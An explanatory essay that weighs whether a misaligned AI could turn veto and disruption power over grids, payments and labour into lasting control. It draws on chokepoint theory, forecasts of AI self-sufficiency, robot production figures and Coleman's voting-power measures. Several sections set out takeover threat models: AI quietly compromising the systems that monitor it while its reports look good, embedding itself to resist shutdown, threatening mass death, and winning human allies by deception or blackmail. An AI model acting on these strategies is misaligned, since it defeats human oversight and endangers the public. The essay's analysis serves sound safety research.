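# Veto and disruption power versus the power to direct outcomes: could an AI gain lasting control by blocking, threatening and withholding?

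## Blocking an outcome and choosing one

Blocking power, or a veto, is the ability to stop something from happening, while directive power is the ability to bring about a particular outcome. A group that can switch off a city's electricity can stop almost everything in it, including trains, lifts, shops, operating theatres and the pumps that carry water to upper floors. But controlling the electricity doesn't by itself let the group decide what the city's schools teach. Teachers would have to write the lessons, parents would have to send their children, and somebody would have to check what was taught month after month. The group could threaten a blackout in the hope that the council would order the change, but the council and the teachers would still have to carry it out.

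This difference matters in writing about how a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could take control of human society. In many takeover scenarios, the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world whatever anyone else does. An AI with that lead would have little reason to bargain. The outcome is harder to judge when an AI can shut off things people depend on but cannot overpower them. It might turn its hold over electricity, payments or communications into lasting control, or it might gain only bargaining power that people can outlast.

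### Chokepoints, cut-offs and threats

A chokepoint is a point in a network through which a flow must pass, so whoever controls it can cut the flow. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) use this idea to build a theory of state coercion. They argue that banks, firms and internet users tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so over time a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. One of their two main cases is SWIFT, a cooperative that runs the system banks use to send one another payment instructions. In 1977 it linked about 500 firms in 22 countries; by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200. The banks built it for speed and efficiency, not as a weapon, but a government with authority over such a hub can shut others out of it. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect.

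On their account, a state needs both authority over the hub and the laws and agencies to use it. In finance, the United States, acting with its allies, had both. On the internet, it had authority over the hubs but no legal means of making American companies cut other countries off, which is partly why it monitored traffic rather than blocking it.

A few more terms describe what the holder of a chokepoint can do. The examples all concern the group that controls the city's electricity.

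| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Degrading or stopping a service or supply that others rely on | The group blacks out the city for an evening |
| Denial | Keeping a service or supply cut off over time | It keeps the city dark for a month |
| Hostage | Something others value, which the holder can harm and spares on conditions | It leaves the hospitals' supply on for as long as the council behaves |
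| Deterrence | A threat meant to stop someone from acting | "If the police enter the control room, the lights go out" |
| Compellence | A threat meant to make someone act, or undo what they have done | "The lights stay off until the schools change their lessons" |

Compelling a target is usually harder than deterring it, because a compelled target has to give way in public. Farrell and Newman nonetheless hold that states at the hubs can use their position to "compel policy change, and deter unwanted actions". A state at a hub needs fewer partners to impose a cut-off, so it will try coercion more often, but Drezner (2020) finds in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that whether the target gives in depends on much the same factors as with ordinary sanctions. When he wrote, American financial sanctions had drawn no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, though penalties on third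 parties had worked against allies in Europe. China appeared to succeed when it withheld rare-earth exports from Japan in a 2010 dispute, but doing so weakened its leverage in the long run. This evidence is about states, which have trade and reputations to protect, and an AI might have neither. Still, in these cases imposing a cut-off was easier than gaining concessions.

### What durable control requires

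Durable control is control over many decisions that lasts even as the controlled party adapts and looks for a way out. Four tests follow from that definition:

1. It covers many decisions. A ransom payment or a single change of policy is a concession.
2. It survives adaptation. People will look for substitutes, build defences and find allies.
3. It does not rest on one threat that somebody can defuse.
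4. The holder can enforce it at a cost it can bear. That cost includes checking whether people comply, and carrying out threats that damage what the holder wants to keep.

The group controlling the power switch does badly on every count. It can make only one demand at a time, hospitals can buy generators, the police can retake the control room, and each day without power damages the economy it hoped to profit from.

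The Norman conquest of England was much more successful. At Hastings in 1066, a few thousand troops defeated the army of a much larger kingdom. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels for an AI takeover, recounts how the Normans then rebuilt landholding, law and church offices so that power ran through their own networks and the native elite lost most of it. The essay uses the case to picture a superintelligent AI with a comparable advantage in planning and coordination. But the conquest lasted because of the rebuilt institutions. Landlords, judges and bishops could carry out the new rulers' wishes where no troops were stationed, and a rebel who burned one castle would have left the rest of the arrangement intact.

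Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a similar standard. They define permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic means of regaining it. They point out that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than the claim that it could bring about such an outcome.

### How dependence could become control

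The best argument that an embedded AI could gain control involves no threats in its early steps. *Takeover Not Required*, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay series that presents individual authors' views, predicts that people will willingly hand over the power grid, the financial system and the internet to AI because doing so works. In 2016, for example, Google used an AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40%. Competition then leads people to supervise the AI less. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the recommendations blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades each day, and earns far more money.

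After that, withdrawal becomes steadily more harmful. If a hospital goes from saving a hundred lives a week to saving two hundred with an AI's help, removing the AI would mean a hundred more deaths every week. It would also be hard for people to agree to switch off together. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government briefly considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes in tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

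Some AI agents might seek this position deliberately. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects savvy agents to "enmesh themselves in essential functions like power grids" and so become harder to deactivate. Drezner's study of economic networks suggests why people might not notice in time. Users feel reassured when nobody has yet used a hub as a weapon, and the longer this lasts, the more they rely on the hub.

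In this scenario, the AI's power to direct outcomes comes from delegation. An AI that already schedules power stations, approves loans and routes freight is choosing outcomes in those fields because people asked it to. Its blocking power only has to deter them from taking that authority back. The AI could then make demands that people would rather meet than suffer a blackout, and use the time to secure its own power supply and supply chains, beyond human supervision. If it succeeded, its position would no longer depend on a threat that people could remove.

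The argument's weak point is its assumption that people cannot reverse the delegation. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may retain the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The Edison story is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the government was proposing a tribute to an inventor. People will accept more disruption to avert a danger, as *Takeover Not Required* partly concedes.

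### Why disruption might run down

*Takeover Not Required* predicts gridlock over an embedded AI because experts will disagree about whether the system is dangerous at all, and people act together against a threat only if they share a belief in it. If the AI deliberately caused a blackout and issued demands, it would quickly settle much of the disagreement on which the embedding argument depends. An embedded AI is therefore hardest to remove while it threatens nobody, but during that time it gains nothing beyond what people have already delegated to it.

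Targets adapt to this kind of coercion. Farrell and Newman argue that states remain in a network only while staying does them more good than harm. After the United States moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from global supply chains, the Chinese government began a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chips. Western threats to cut Russia off from SWIFT encouraged Russian interest in alternative payment systems. Drezner adds that many attempts at this sort of coercion have failed because the likely targets anticipated them. People can also prepare early for coercion by an AI. *SoK* (2026), a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, recommends giving AI systems that take high-risk or irreversible actions only limited, observable and reversible authority, with human fallback in place. Each fallback makes a demand easier to refuse. But adaptation takes time. Farrell and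 Newman expect networks to resist change in the short to medium term, and a city without water has much less time to adapt than a government planning a chip industry.

Sceptics of a violent AI takeover also argue that an AI able to win a war might still do better by trading and growing rich within the existing legal system. War would use up resources and carry some risk of defeat. If people are easy to beat, they pose little threat, so the AI would gain little by beating them. The sceptics further doubt that AIs would act together. Different developers will train different systems, and even copies of one system may not share aims. The ability to coordinate will probably grow gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond. The sceptics take more seriously the possibility that AIs would unite over a shared grievance, and suggest giving AIs legal rights to make this less likely.

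There are good replies to this sceptical case. People who pose no direct threat can still build a rival AI. The damage from a war might look trivial to an AI that expects to control everything afterwards. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may have to use its advantage quickly or lose it. Visible harm does not guarantee a response either, as decades of warnings about climate change show. The sceptical case also concerns only violence. Some who make it expect AIs to gather most of the world's wealth lawfully, leaving people with their property and rights but comparatively little power.

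### Power over people and power to act

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. He distinguishes power-over from power-to. Power-over, a concept he takes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, and it comes close to directive power. Power-to is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. The usual argument that AIs will seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. This argument concerns power-to, which one party can gain without anyone losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich while her patients become healthier. Inferring that humans will lose power because AI will gain it therefore confuses power-to with power-over.

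Bales then distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means that AIs hold illegitimate power over people, incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives, and disenfranchisement means that humanity has no influence over the direction of civilisation. An AI that caused a long blackout would incapacitate a city's residents, but it would dominate them only if they began to obey it. The blackout alone would not give anyone a say in the city's future.

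Bales thinks the argument can be repaired, because AIs might want power over people in order to direct their labour or stop them interfering. This reasoning applies most directly in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where AIs are strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their work or fear their resistance. He leaves open whether the zone exists. An AI that takes hostages is presumably in or near it, since a much stronger one would not have to bargain. The repaired argument also requires that force serve the AI better than trade. Bales doubts that it inevitably would, because people would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled and might find allies among the other AIs.

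Power-to is dangerous in a different way, because an AI with goals that no quantity of resources would satisfy could take what people need without ever giving them an order. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if one grants several strong claims about AI goals and capabilities. He considers the arguments for those claims speculative and the question unsettled, though he leans towards scepticism.

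In one of his scenarios, humans are the party that can only threaten. AI systems control most of the galaxy, but the humans on Earth hold weapons so destructive, and so certain to survive a first strike, that taking the planet is not worth the risk. People could keep a flourishing civilisation of their own but would have no say in anything beyond it. An AI whose only asset was a threat might be in the same position, safe from shutdown while people decided everything else. Whether that would be enough for it depends on its goals and on whether it still needed human labour to keep running.

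## What an AI would need from people: help or only non-interference

An AI's chips need constant electricity, cooling whenever they are working, and eventually replacement. Cables, drives and circuit boards also fail and need repair, and an AI that wants to grow needs new buildings and power stations. People do most of the physical work of meeting these needs. An AI may need their help, or it may need only their non-interference, meaning that nobody shuts it down, retrains it, attacks it or cuts it off. The difference matters because a threat can keep people out of a data centre more easily than it can get them to repair the cooling pumps inside.

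### What keeps an AI running

Electricity is the most urgent need. A data centre shuts down soon after its supply fails, once its batteries and backup generators run out. Some power sources can keep running for much longer without people. A coal station needs fuel and a crew every day, but a solar farm can run for months with little attention, and fuel stocks would last longer if most other customers stopped using power. Cooling can also run for a time without people. Software already helps to control cooling systems, as it did at Google in 2016, but people still have to repair leaks.

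Repairs can wait a little. Operators can move work from a broken server to a working one, so a neglected data centre loses capacity gradually. Replacement chips can wait longer, because chips keep working for years. An AI would not have to control a chip factory today if it could be confident of having one later. It would need new construction only if it wanted more capacity or a safer site.

An AI satisfied with its present hardware could therefore get by for a while if people left it and its power supply alone. Eventually both would need repairs. People might do this work for their own reasons, like a grid engineer who supplies a whole region and so powers the data centre too. The AI might also get people to do it by paying, deceiving or coercing them, or machines might do it instead.

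| Need | People carry on | Paid | Deceived | Coerced | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grid staff supply the whole region | A front company buys power | The utility thinks its customer is an ordinary business | Operators obey to avert a wider blackout | Solar panels run with little tending |
| Cooling | Site staff service the pumps as usual | A contractor does the upkeep | False readings hide what the servers are doing | A site manager gives in to blackmail | Software adjusts the system; people mend it |
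| Repairs | Technicians replace failed parts | Freelancers follow instructions | Work orders look routine | Technicians work under threat | Robots do some tasks in trials |
| Replacement chips | Factories sell to any buyer | A human ally places the order | The order carries a real company's name | A threatened government orders the sale | Chip factories still need staff |
| New construction | Firms build data centres for profit | An ally hires builders | Builders install hidden back doors | A state hands over land and labour | Robots drill holes in concrete |

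When people have their own reasons to keep doing the work an AI depends on, the AI gets their help without asking and needs only that nobody tells them to stop. Non-interference therefore includes a good deal of help, and an AI that demands not to be "cut off" is demanding that other people keep working for it. For example, if a power company stops selling electricity to a data centre, the servers shut down, even though the company has attacked nobody and has only stopped serving a customer.

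### Self-sufficient AI

An AI would need no help from people if machines did all the work needed to keep it running. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defined this condition in *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026). She describes a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems together with their chips, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. The AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

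Without people's help, the AIs would have to repair power stations and the buildings that house their chips. At first they might improve their software so that more copies of them fit on the same hardware. Once those improvements ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put them. In the long run they would also have to find new materials as old sources ran down, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

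Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten. Her milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AIs were able to run power stations but people were still running them, the AIs might not manage to build enough robots in time after everyone died. She doubts deployment would lag ability by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate their own work. Before then, she expects a confusing period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

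Cotra chose the milestone because AIs that killed every human before reaching it would also destroy themselves. But AIs would not have to reach it to gain control. Cotra thinks it plausible that they could take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. This leaves open how they would get people to do those tasks.

### Lee's objections

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks AI self-sufficiency is much further off than Cotra does. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, their conversation for the magazine *Asterisk*, they gave forecasts that barely overlap. Lee's median is 50 years. He puts the chance that it happens within 20 years at under 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

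Lee's first reason is repair. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions and heals when it is cut. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need fixing after a few days. If a motor in the elbow grinds down every week, the robot isn't worth having, even if it walks well. Lee had seen small delivery robots work well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots still weren't everywhere. He thinks that going from one robot with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones would take another 10 to 20 years.

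Tacit knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. Lee accepts that people will try, but he isn't sure automation would speed up the factories much.

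Physical tasks are also scattered. People have to climb telephone poles, pull cable through crawl spaces and work at a particular mine in Chile. A machine may do 99% of each job, but a person has to be there for the remaining 1%, so the people needed could not all live in one town.

Much of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited mainly by their hardware or by the AI that controls them. Cotra suspects it is the AI. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful, and the remaining limit would be how many robots factories can build. Lee thinks hands, durability and cost are serious problems in themselves. Cotra also thinks very intelligent AIs could do without robots by directing laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might need a new approach that takes decades to develop.

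### How many people would an AI need?

In their conversation, Cotra raised a weaker milestone, in which AIs tell people wearing cameras and earpieces what to do, so the people would need no expertise. Lee agreed that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything cost-effectively, if the people were willing, but he doubted that they would put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people an AI would need. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might do nearly all the physical work, with only thousands of people filling the gaps, as workers in highly automated factories do when they move parts between machines. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people, though he later admitted that he didn't know the figure. He pointed out that if an AI needed only a thousand people, it wouldn't need any, because it could use bad robots and constantly repair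 or replace them. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people.

The number of people an AI needs affects which of the five ways of getting their labour could work. An AI might secretly pay, deceive or blackmail a few thousand people in one place. Tens of millions of workers would need food, housing, hospitals and schools, and they would include power engineers and miners in many countries. No AI could secretly control them all, so for now it could realistically get their labour only if they kept working for their own reasons. Their refusal would also be harder to overcome. thezvi's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* makes the related point that people can influence a system by not turning up to do its work, but only while it needs them.

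Cotra would like somebody to map the whole industry behind AI, count the people it can't do without and track that number over time. Until then, the estimates are mostly intuition. In a later post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she says output in every major sector would fall to zero without human labour. If nobody could do farm work, for example, tractors and harvesters would sit idle. She calls a sector "adequate" once machines can produce anything in it unaided, however badly. She thinks AI research may be close to that point, or even past it, but producing chips and power without people would still require robots that can do a very wide range of work.

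### What machines could do in late 2026

Manufacturers make far fewer humanoid robots than this would take. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that they produced about 16,000 in 2025. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) puts the figure at more than 20,000, with only about 10% going into real-world use. Production is growing fast. The research firm IDC counted close to 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, up 432% on a year earlier, and about 70% of them went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a lower count of about 19,100, with more than 70% going to industrial and commercial uses.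 The shares differ so much probably because commercial use was defined differently in the two counts.

The humanoid robots that companies have put to work do narrow jobs. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic bins in a warehouse in Georgia. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure AI's robots loaded over 90,000 metal parts in 11 months before Figure retired them. Sellers notes that each deployment covers a single task in one controlled area. The consultancy Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to put humanoids into full production in factories or supply chains by 2028.

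A Chinese car-parts factory illustrates the difficulty of replacing human workers with robots. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, the factory's robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. They now succeed more than 98% of the time, but they take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, against about 15 for a skilled worker. The report predicts that robots will be unable to do skilled tasks such as welding and assembling wiring for at least eight years.

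Data centres are an easier place to start using robots, since their floors are flat and their equipment is standardised. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) describes trials in which robots replace network cables, restart servers and reseat hardware. According to tbreak, two-armed robots have been handling cables in tests at an Iowa site since June 2025, but they are slower than technicians. A separate inventory robot can't tell a red indicator light from a green one, so people still do some of the checks. One Meta worker guessed that a successful cable robot could take over as much as 80% of some technicians' work. However, Techstrong.it reports that Meta found robots unsuited for now to the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which run AI. Google is also testing robots to handle hard drives, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data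 center hard drives and equipment*. In construction, Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* highlights machines that drill holes in concrete slabs. People still repair all these machines.

Ordinary factories have also added robots without replacing all their workers. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide. South Korea has the highest ratio, at 1,066, or about nine workers for each robot. This fits Lee's expectation that most firms will buy specialised machines and keep people to load and mend them.

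Even after a breakthrough in robots' abilities, it would take time to get enough robots into power stations and mines. Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production could grow if, at the end of 2027, humanoid robots could suddenly do most manual work and demand became almost unlimited. The tightest bottleneck is precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Present supplies would allow at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, and new reducer factories take six to nine months to build in China at best and two years or more in the West. They conclude that 1.5 to 3 million robots a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. At that rate, it would take several more years to match tens of millions of workers. Production could grow faster than this, because their estimate assumes that human engineers run the expansion and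 mostly leaves out robots that help to build more robots.

In the *Asterisk* conversation, Lee said that rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, so the growth in 2026 counts somewhat against him. But few of the new robots do productive work, and their cost and repairability, which he also wanted to watch, remain unproven.

### The case that non-interference is enough

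An AI might not have to wait for robots, or even ask for anything, if people unknowingly built what it needed. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast, Patel asks the researcher Carl Shulman how a takeover could happen, and Shulman begins with computer security. The software that trains an AI, monitors it and might one day detect its lies runs on computers. If AIs could hack those computers, or put weaknesses into systems that people asked them to design, they could disable the controls while the reports to their developers still looked good.

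People would then think they had solved the safety problem and would build more computers, chip factories and robots. Companies would want the profits, and governments would fear falling behind their rivals. The AIs would gain from staying quiet, since large server farms are few and easy to find. Eventually people might give an order to a largely automated military and find that it did not obey. In this scenario the AIs get vast amounts of human help without having to threaten anyone, and until the end they only need to avoid being discovered.

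Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues on his blog Cold Takes that AIs wouldn't need to own an economy before they moved against people. He assumes that people develop an AI about as capable as a human working remotely, and that many such AIs cooperate against humanity. From estimates of the computing power needed to train and run such an AI, he calculates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. People would make many more because the copies are profitable, and most would behave well while they waited for an opportunity.

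The AIs' weakness, he says, is that people could attack or switch off the places where most of the servers are. So the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a site they control where they can safely run servers and factories. It could be fairly small, and human allies could rent or buy it so that it officially belonged to people. The AIs might win these allies over by deception, threats, money or honest promises of good treatment later. Or the AIs could keep using a company's servers while its staff saw only ordinary work. From such a base they could earn money, design weapons and recruit more allies. Governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries, especially if they were unsure how dangerous it was.

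This argument has gaps. One reader commented on the essay that a takeover would be bad for almost everyone, whereas a civil war has supporters on each side, so clear warning signs should bring people together, though the reader granted that they might not. AIs also may not act together, a doubt that sceptics of a violent takeover have raised. Karnofsky replies that AIs developed in very similar ways have at least a reasonable chance of sharing goals or finding it easier to coordinate with one another than with people.

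Karnofsky's comparison with small countries also works against him in one respect, because small countries depend on trade. An AI headquarters with its own factory would still buy chips, spare parts, machine tools and probably electricity from outsiders. It would need them to keep selling, and if its hidden purpose came out, governments could stop the sales without using force. He does show that an AI might need far less property than a whole economy, but the AI would still need the economy around it to keep working.

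Shulman acknowledges similar limits. People can physically destroy the AIs' servers until the AIs have infrastructure independent of people or control society. He says global supply chains help protect people if AIs reveal themselves early, but much less if the AIs stay hidden and the main supply chains build everything for them. He also calls the AIs' situation astonishingly difficult in one respect. While people still controlled the training, the AIs would have to perform well on everything people could check, including plans for putting down a robot rebellion.

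### How large a demand non-interference is

Once an AI has revealed itself, it has to ask for non-interference or enforce it. Shulman thinks it might act early if it feared discovery or expected a newer AI to replace it. It could then threaten mass death and demand that people leave it alone while it built robots that could survive without them. He calls this a starting position for bargaining and says it would not be enough on its own to take over everything.

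Even if an AI needed people only to leave it alone, it would need this from every government able to destroy its servers or cut off their supplies, including governments elected years after the AI made its threat. It would also need developers not to train a rival AI. All of them would have to hold back until the AI could do without people. As an invented example, suppose that ten governments could each stop the AI, and that each has a 99% chance of leaving it alone in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten leave it alone is about 90% for one year, 61% over five years, 37% over ten and less than 1% over fifty.

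Real governments do not decide independently. Fear of the same weapon could restrain all of them at once, and an AI that grew stronger each year would become harder to attack. But one government's successful strike might encourage others. The calculation only shows why the dispute between Cotra and Lee matters. An AI five years from self-sufficiency would need people to hold back for a short time, while one fifty years away would need something closer to permanent obedience.

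An alliance with one country could reduce the help an AI needs from people. Shulman suggests that AIs might offer advanced technology to countries behind in the AI race, in return for workers and sites for server farms. They might also strengthen a friendly country so quickly that others would be afraid to attack it. The AI would then need active help from only one government, as long as the others were afraid enough not to interfere. But the ally would control the AI's power supply, and it could ask for more whenever the AI needed something.

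An alternative is for AIs to take over one country and build the robots there. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* outlines such a plan and suggests that it might take about a year, ending with a robotic economy comparable in size to the whole world's. Denain and Rivière's estimates make that look very fast, since a leading manufacturing country would need much of the first year just to build the factories. The essay says that the country would be most vulnerable to outside attack during this stage. It adds that AIs could rule without robots by enslaving people, but would still be exposed because, unlike people, they need a constant supply of electricity.

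Dependence on human workers and industry limits what an AI could gain by wrecking the economy. A long national blackout would stop the factories that make its replacement transformers and the lorries that deliver its spare parts, and it might drive away the crews who run its power station. An AI could try to spare its own supplies, for example by cutting electricity to cities while keeping its servers running. But the people who maintain those servers live in the cities and depend on the same shops, roads and hospitals, so the more harm it did, the fewer of them would be able or willing to keep working.

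The restraint would disappear if the AI had what Shulman calls a seed, a hidden set of equipment able to rebuild industry from scratch. Since AIs may care little about losing individual copies, a group with a seed could destroy almost everything else, including most of its own servers. Shulman says a seed would be a very extreme technological demand. With present technology the equipment would have to be enormous, because chip factories rely on huge supply chains. The AIs would first need to invent something far more compact, and until they did, they would depend on much of what they could threaten to destroy.

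## Measuring the power to block and the power to initiate

An AI that needs only to be left alone must be able to stop people from acting, while one that needs their help must be able to get them to act. In 1971 the American sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures of these two abilities for the simple case of a vote. His paper is widely cited, but the economist Dennis Leech argues in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (2002) that most writers on voting have missed its point. They treat his measures as another version of an older index, which gives each voter a single figure for power and so hides the difference between stopping a decision and bringing one about.

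### Coleman's three measures

Suppose that a body has *n* members, who each vote for or against a proposal. Some may have more votes than others, and the proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a fixed number, the quota. Since each member can go either way, there are 2^n possible combinations of supporters, from nobody to everybody. Let *w* be the number of combinations that pass the proposal. A member is decisive in a winning combination if the proposal would fail without that member's support, and *h* is the number of winning combinations in which this is so. Coleman's measures are then:

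- The body's power to act is w / 2^n, the share of all combinations that pass the proposal.
- A member's power to prevent action is h / w, the share of winning combinations that the member could turn into losing ones by withdrawing.
- A member's power to initiate action is h / (2^n − w), the share of losing combinations that the member could turn into winning ones by joining.

The same *h* appears in both of the member's measures because every winning combination that loses when the member leaves becomes a losing combination that wins when the member joins. One measure divides *h* by *w*, the number of winning combinations, and the other divides it by the number of losing combinations. If proposals hardly ever pass, *w* is small, so the same few decisive votes make up a large share of the wins and a tiny share of the losses.

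Suppose a body of five has one large member with three votes and four small members with one each, and a proposal needs four votes to pass. There are 32 possible combinations of members in favour. The large member can pass a proposal with at least one of the others, which gives 15 winning combinations. The four small members can also pass it without the large one, which makes 16. The large member is decisive in 14 of these. In the other two, all four small members are in favour and win with or without it. Since 16 combinations win and 16 lose, the large member's power to prevent and its power to initiate are both 14/16, or 0.875.

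If the quota rises to five, the small members can no longer win by themselves. The large member can win with two, three or four of them, which gives 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 winning combinations, and it is decisive in all 11. It now has a complete veto, but by joining it could turn only 11 of the 21 losing combinations into winning ones.

| Votes needed | Winning combinations (*w*) | Large member decisive (*h*) | Body's power to act | Large member's power to prevent | Large member's power to initiate |
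|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

Raising the quota above five votes doesn't increase the large member's blocking power, which is already total. It only means that the large member needs more of the others to pass a proposal. At seven votes, a proposal needs all five members, so each of them, large or small, can block any proposal but has almost no power to initiate.

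A dictator would score 1 on both measures. The large member would be a dictator if it had five votes instead of three and the quota were five, because it could pass any proposal alone and nobody could pass one without it. A dictator and a member with only a veto both score 1 on the power to prevent action, so that measure doesn't distinguish between them.

### The American veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, gives its members votes roughly in proportion to the money they put in. Its board of governors takes ordinary decisions by simple majority, but some important decisions need 85% of the votes. In 1999 the United States had 17.55%, enough to block any of those decisions by itself. Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, calculated Coleman's measures for that year's 178 members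 under a range of possible majority requirements.

| Majority needed | Board's power to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent | Japan's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.03 | Almost 1 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 85% | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.998 | 0.00001 |

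With an 85% majority requirement, the United States could block everything, but its vote would turn only about one losing combination in 80,000 into a winning one. The rule also removes most of its advantage over other members. Japan had little more than a third as many votes and no veto, yet at 85% its scores were almost the same as those of the United States. With a simple majority, the United States would lose its veto but could still stop about three-quarters of the combinations that would otherwise pass, and its power to get its own proposals through would be just as great. Leech concluded that if the United States wanted more influence in the IMF, it should support simple majorities for every decision.

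John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the negotiations over the IMF, had made much the same point before it existed. The American plan required a four-fifths majority on a few major issues. Leech puts the planned American share of the votes at 33%, while The Spectator (1943) reported 25%, but either would have been enough for a veto. According to Hansard's *International Clearing Union*, the official record of the debate, Keynes told the House of Lords on 18 May 1943 that the rule might let the gold-producing countries stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar, even if far too much gold was flowing in. He thought the American plan would in some ways require its members to give up more sovereignty than the British one. In a letter two months later, which Leech quotes, he wrote that the rule would "limit the power of the US with respect to changes it may desire"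 as much as it helped the US to stop changes it disliked.

The Americans got their veto anyway, because they didn't trust the new bodies. This was reasonable for a country that mainly feared what others might do. When the United States wanted to reduce its financial contribution in 1969, the IMF raised the special majority from 80% to 85% so that the veto would survive. A veto suits a party that wants to keep things as they are. An AI that only wanted to keep running might be such a party, but an AI with plans for the rest of the world would need the power to initiate, which the Americans gave up.

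The IMF figures aren't a forecast of how often it will act, because its members rarely hold formal votes. They talk until they reach a consensus, and they have repeatedly agreed to raise their contributions, which requires an 85% majority. Leech accepts this, but argues that all the members know how a vote would go and bargain accordingly.

### Raising a fire alarm

Some actions need only one person, as in Coleman's example of a fire alarm that anyone in a building can raise. In the five-member body, this is a quota of one vote. The alarm sounds in 31 of the 32 combinations, all except the one where nobody wants it. Each member could turn that single losing combination into a winning one, so each has a power to initiate of 1. But a member can prevent the alarm only when nobody else wants to raise it, which happens in one of the 31 winning combinations, so each member's power to prevent is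 about 0.03.

These are the figures for a quota of seven with the two measures swapped. The building stays quiet only if all five people leave the alarm alone, so any one of them can veto the quiet. Similarly, a group that can black out a city has a veto over its electricity supply. Whether this counts as a power to block or a power to initiate depends on whether the "action" is keeping the lights on or turning them off.

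Coleman also considers farmers whose land adjoins a stream. Any one of them can decide to pollute it, but stopping the pollution or cleaning up the water would probably take a majority decision. So one party can easily do harm, and the others may find it hard to organise a response even if almost all of them want one.

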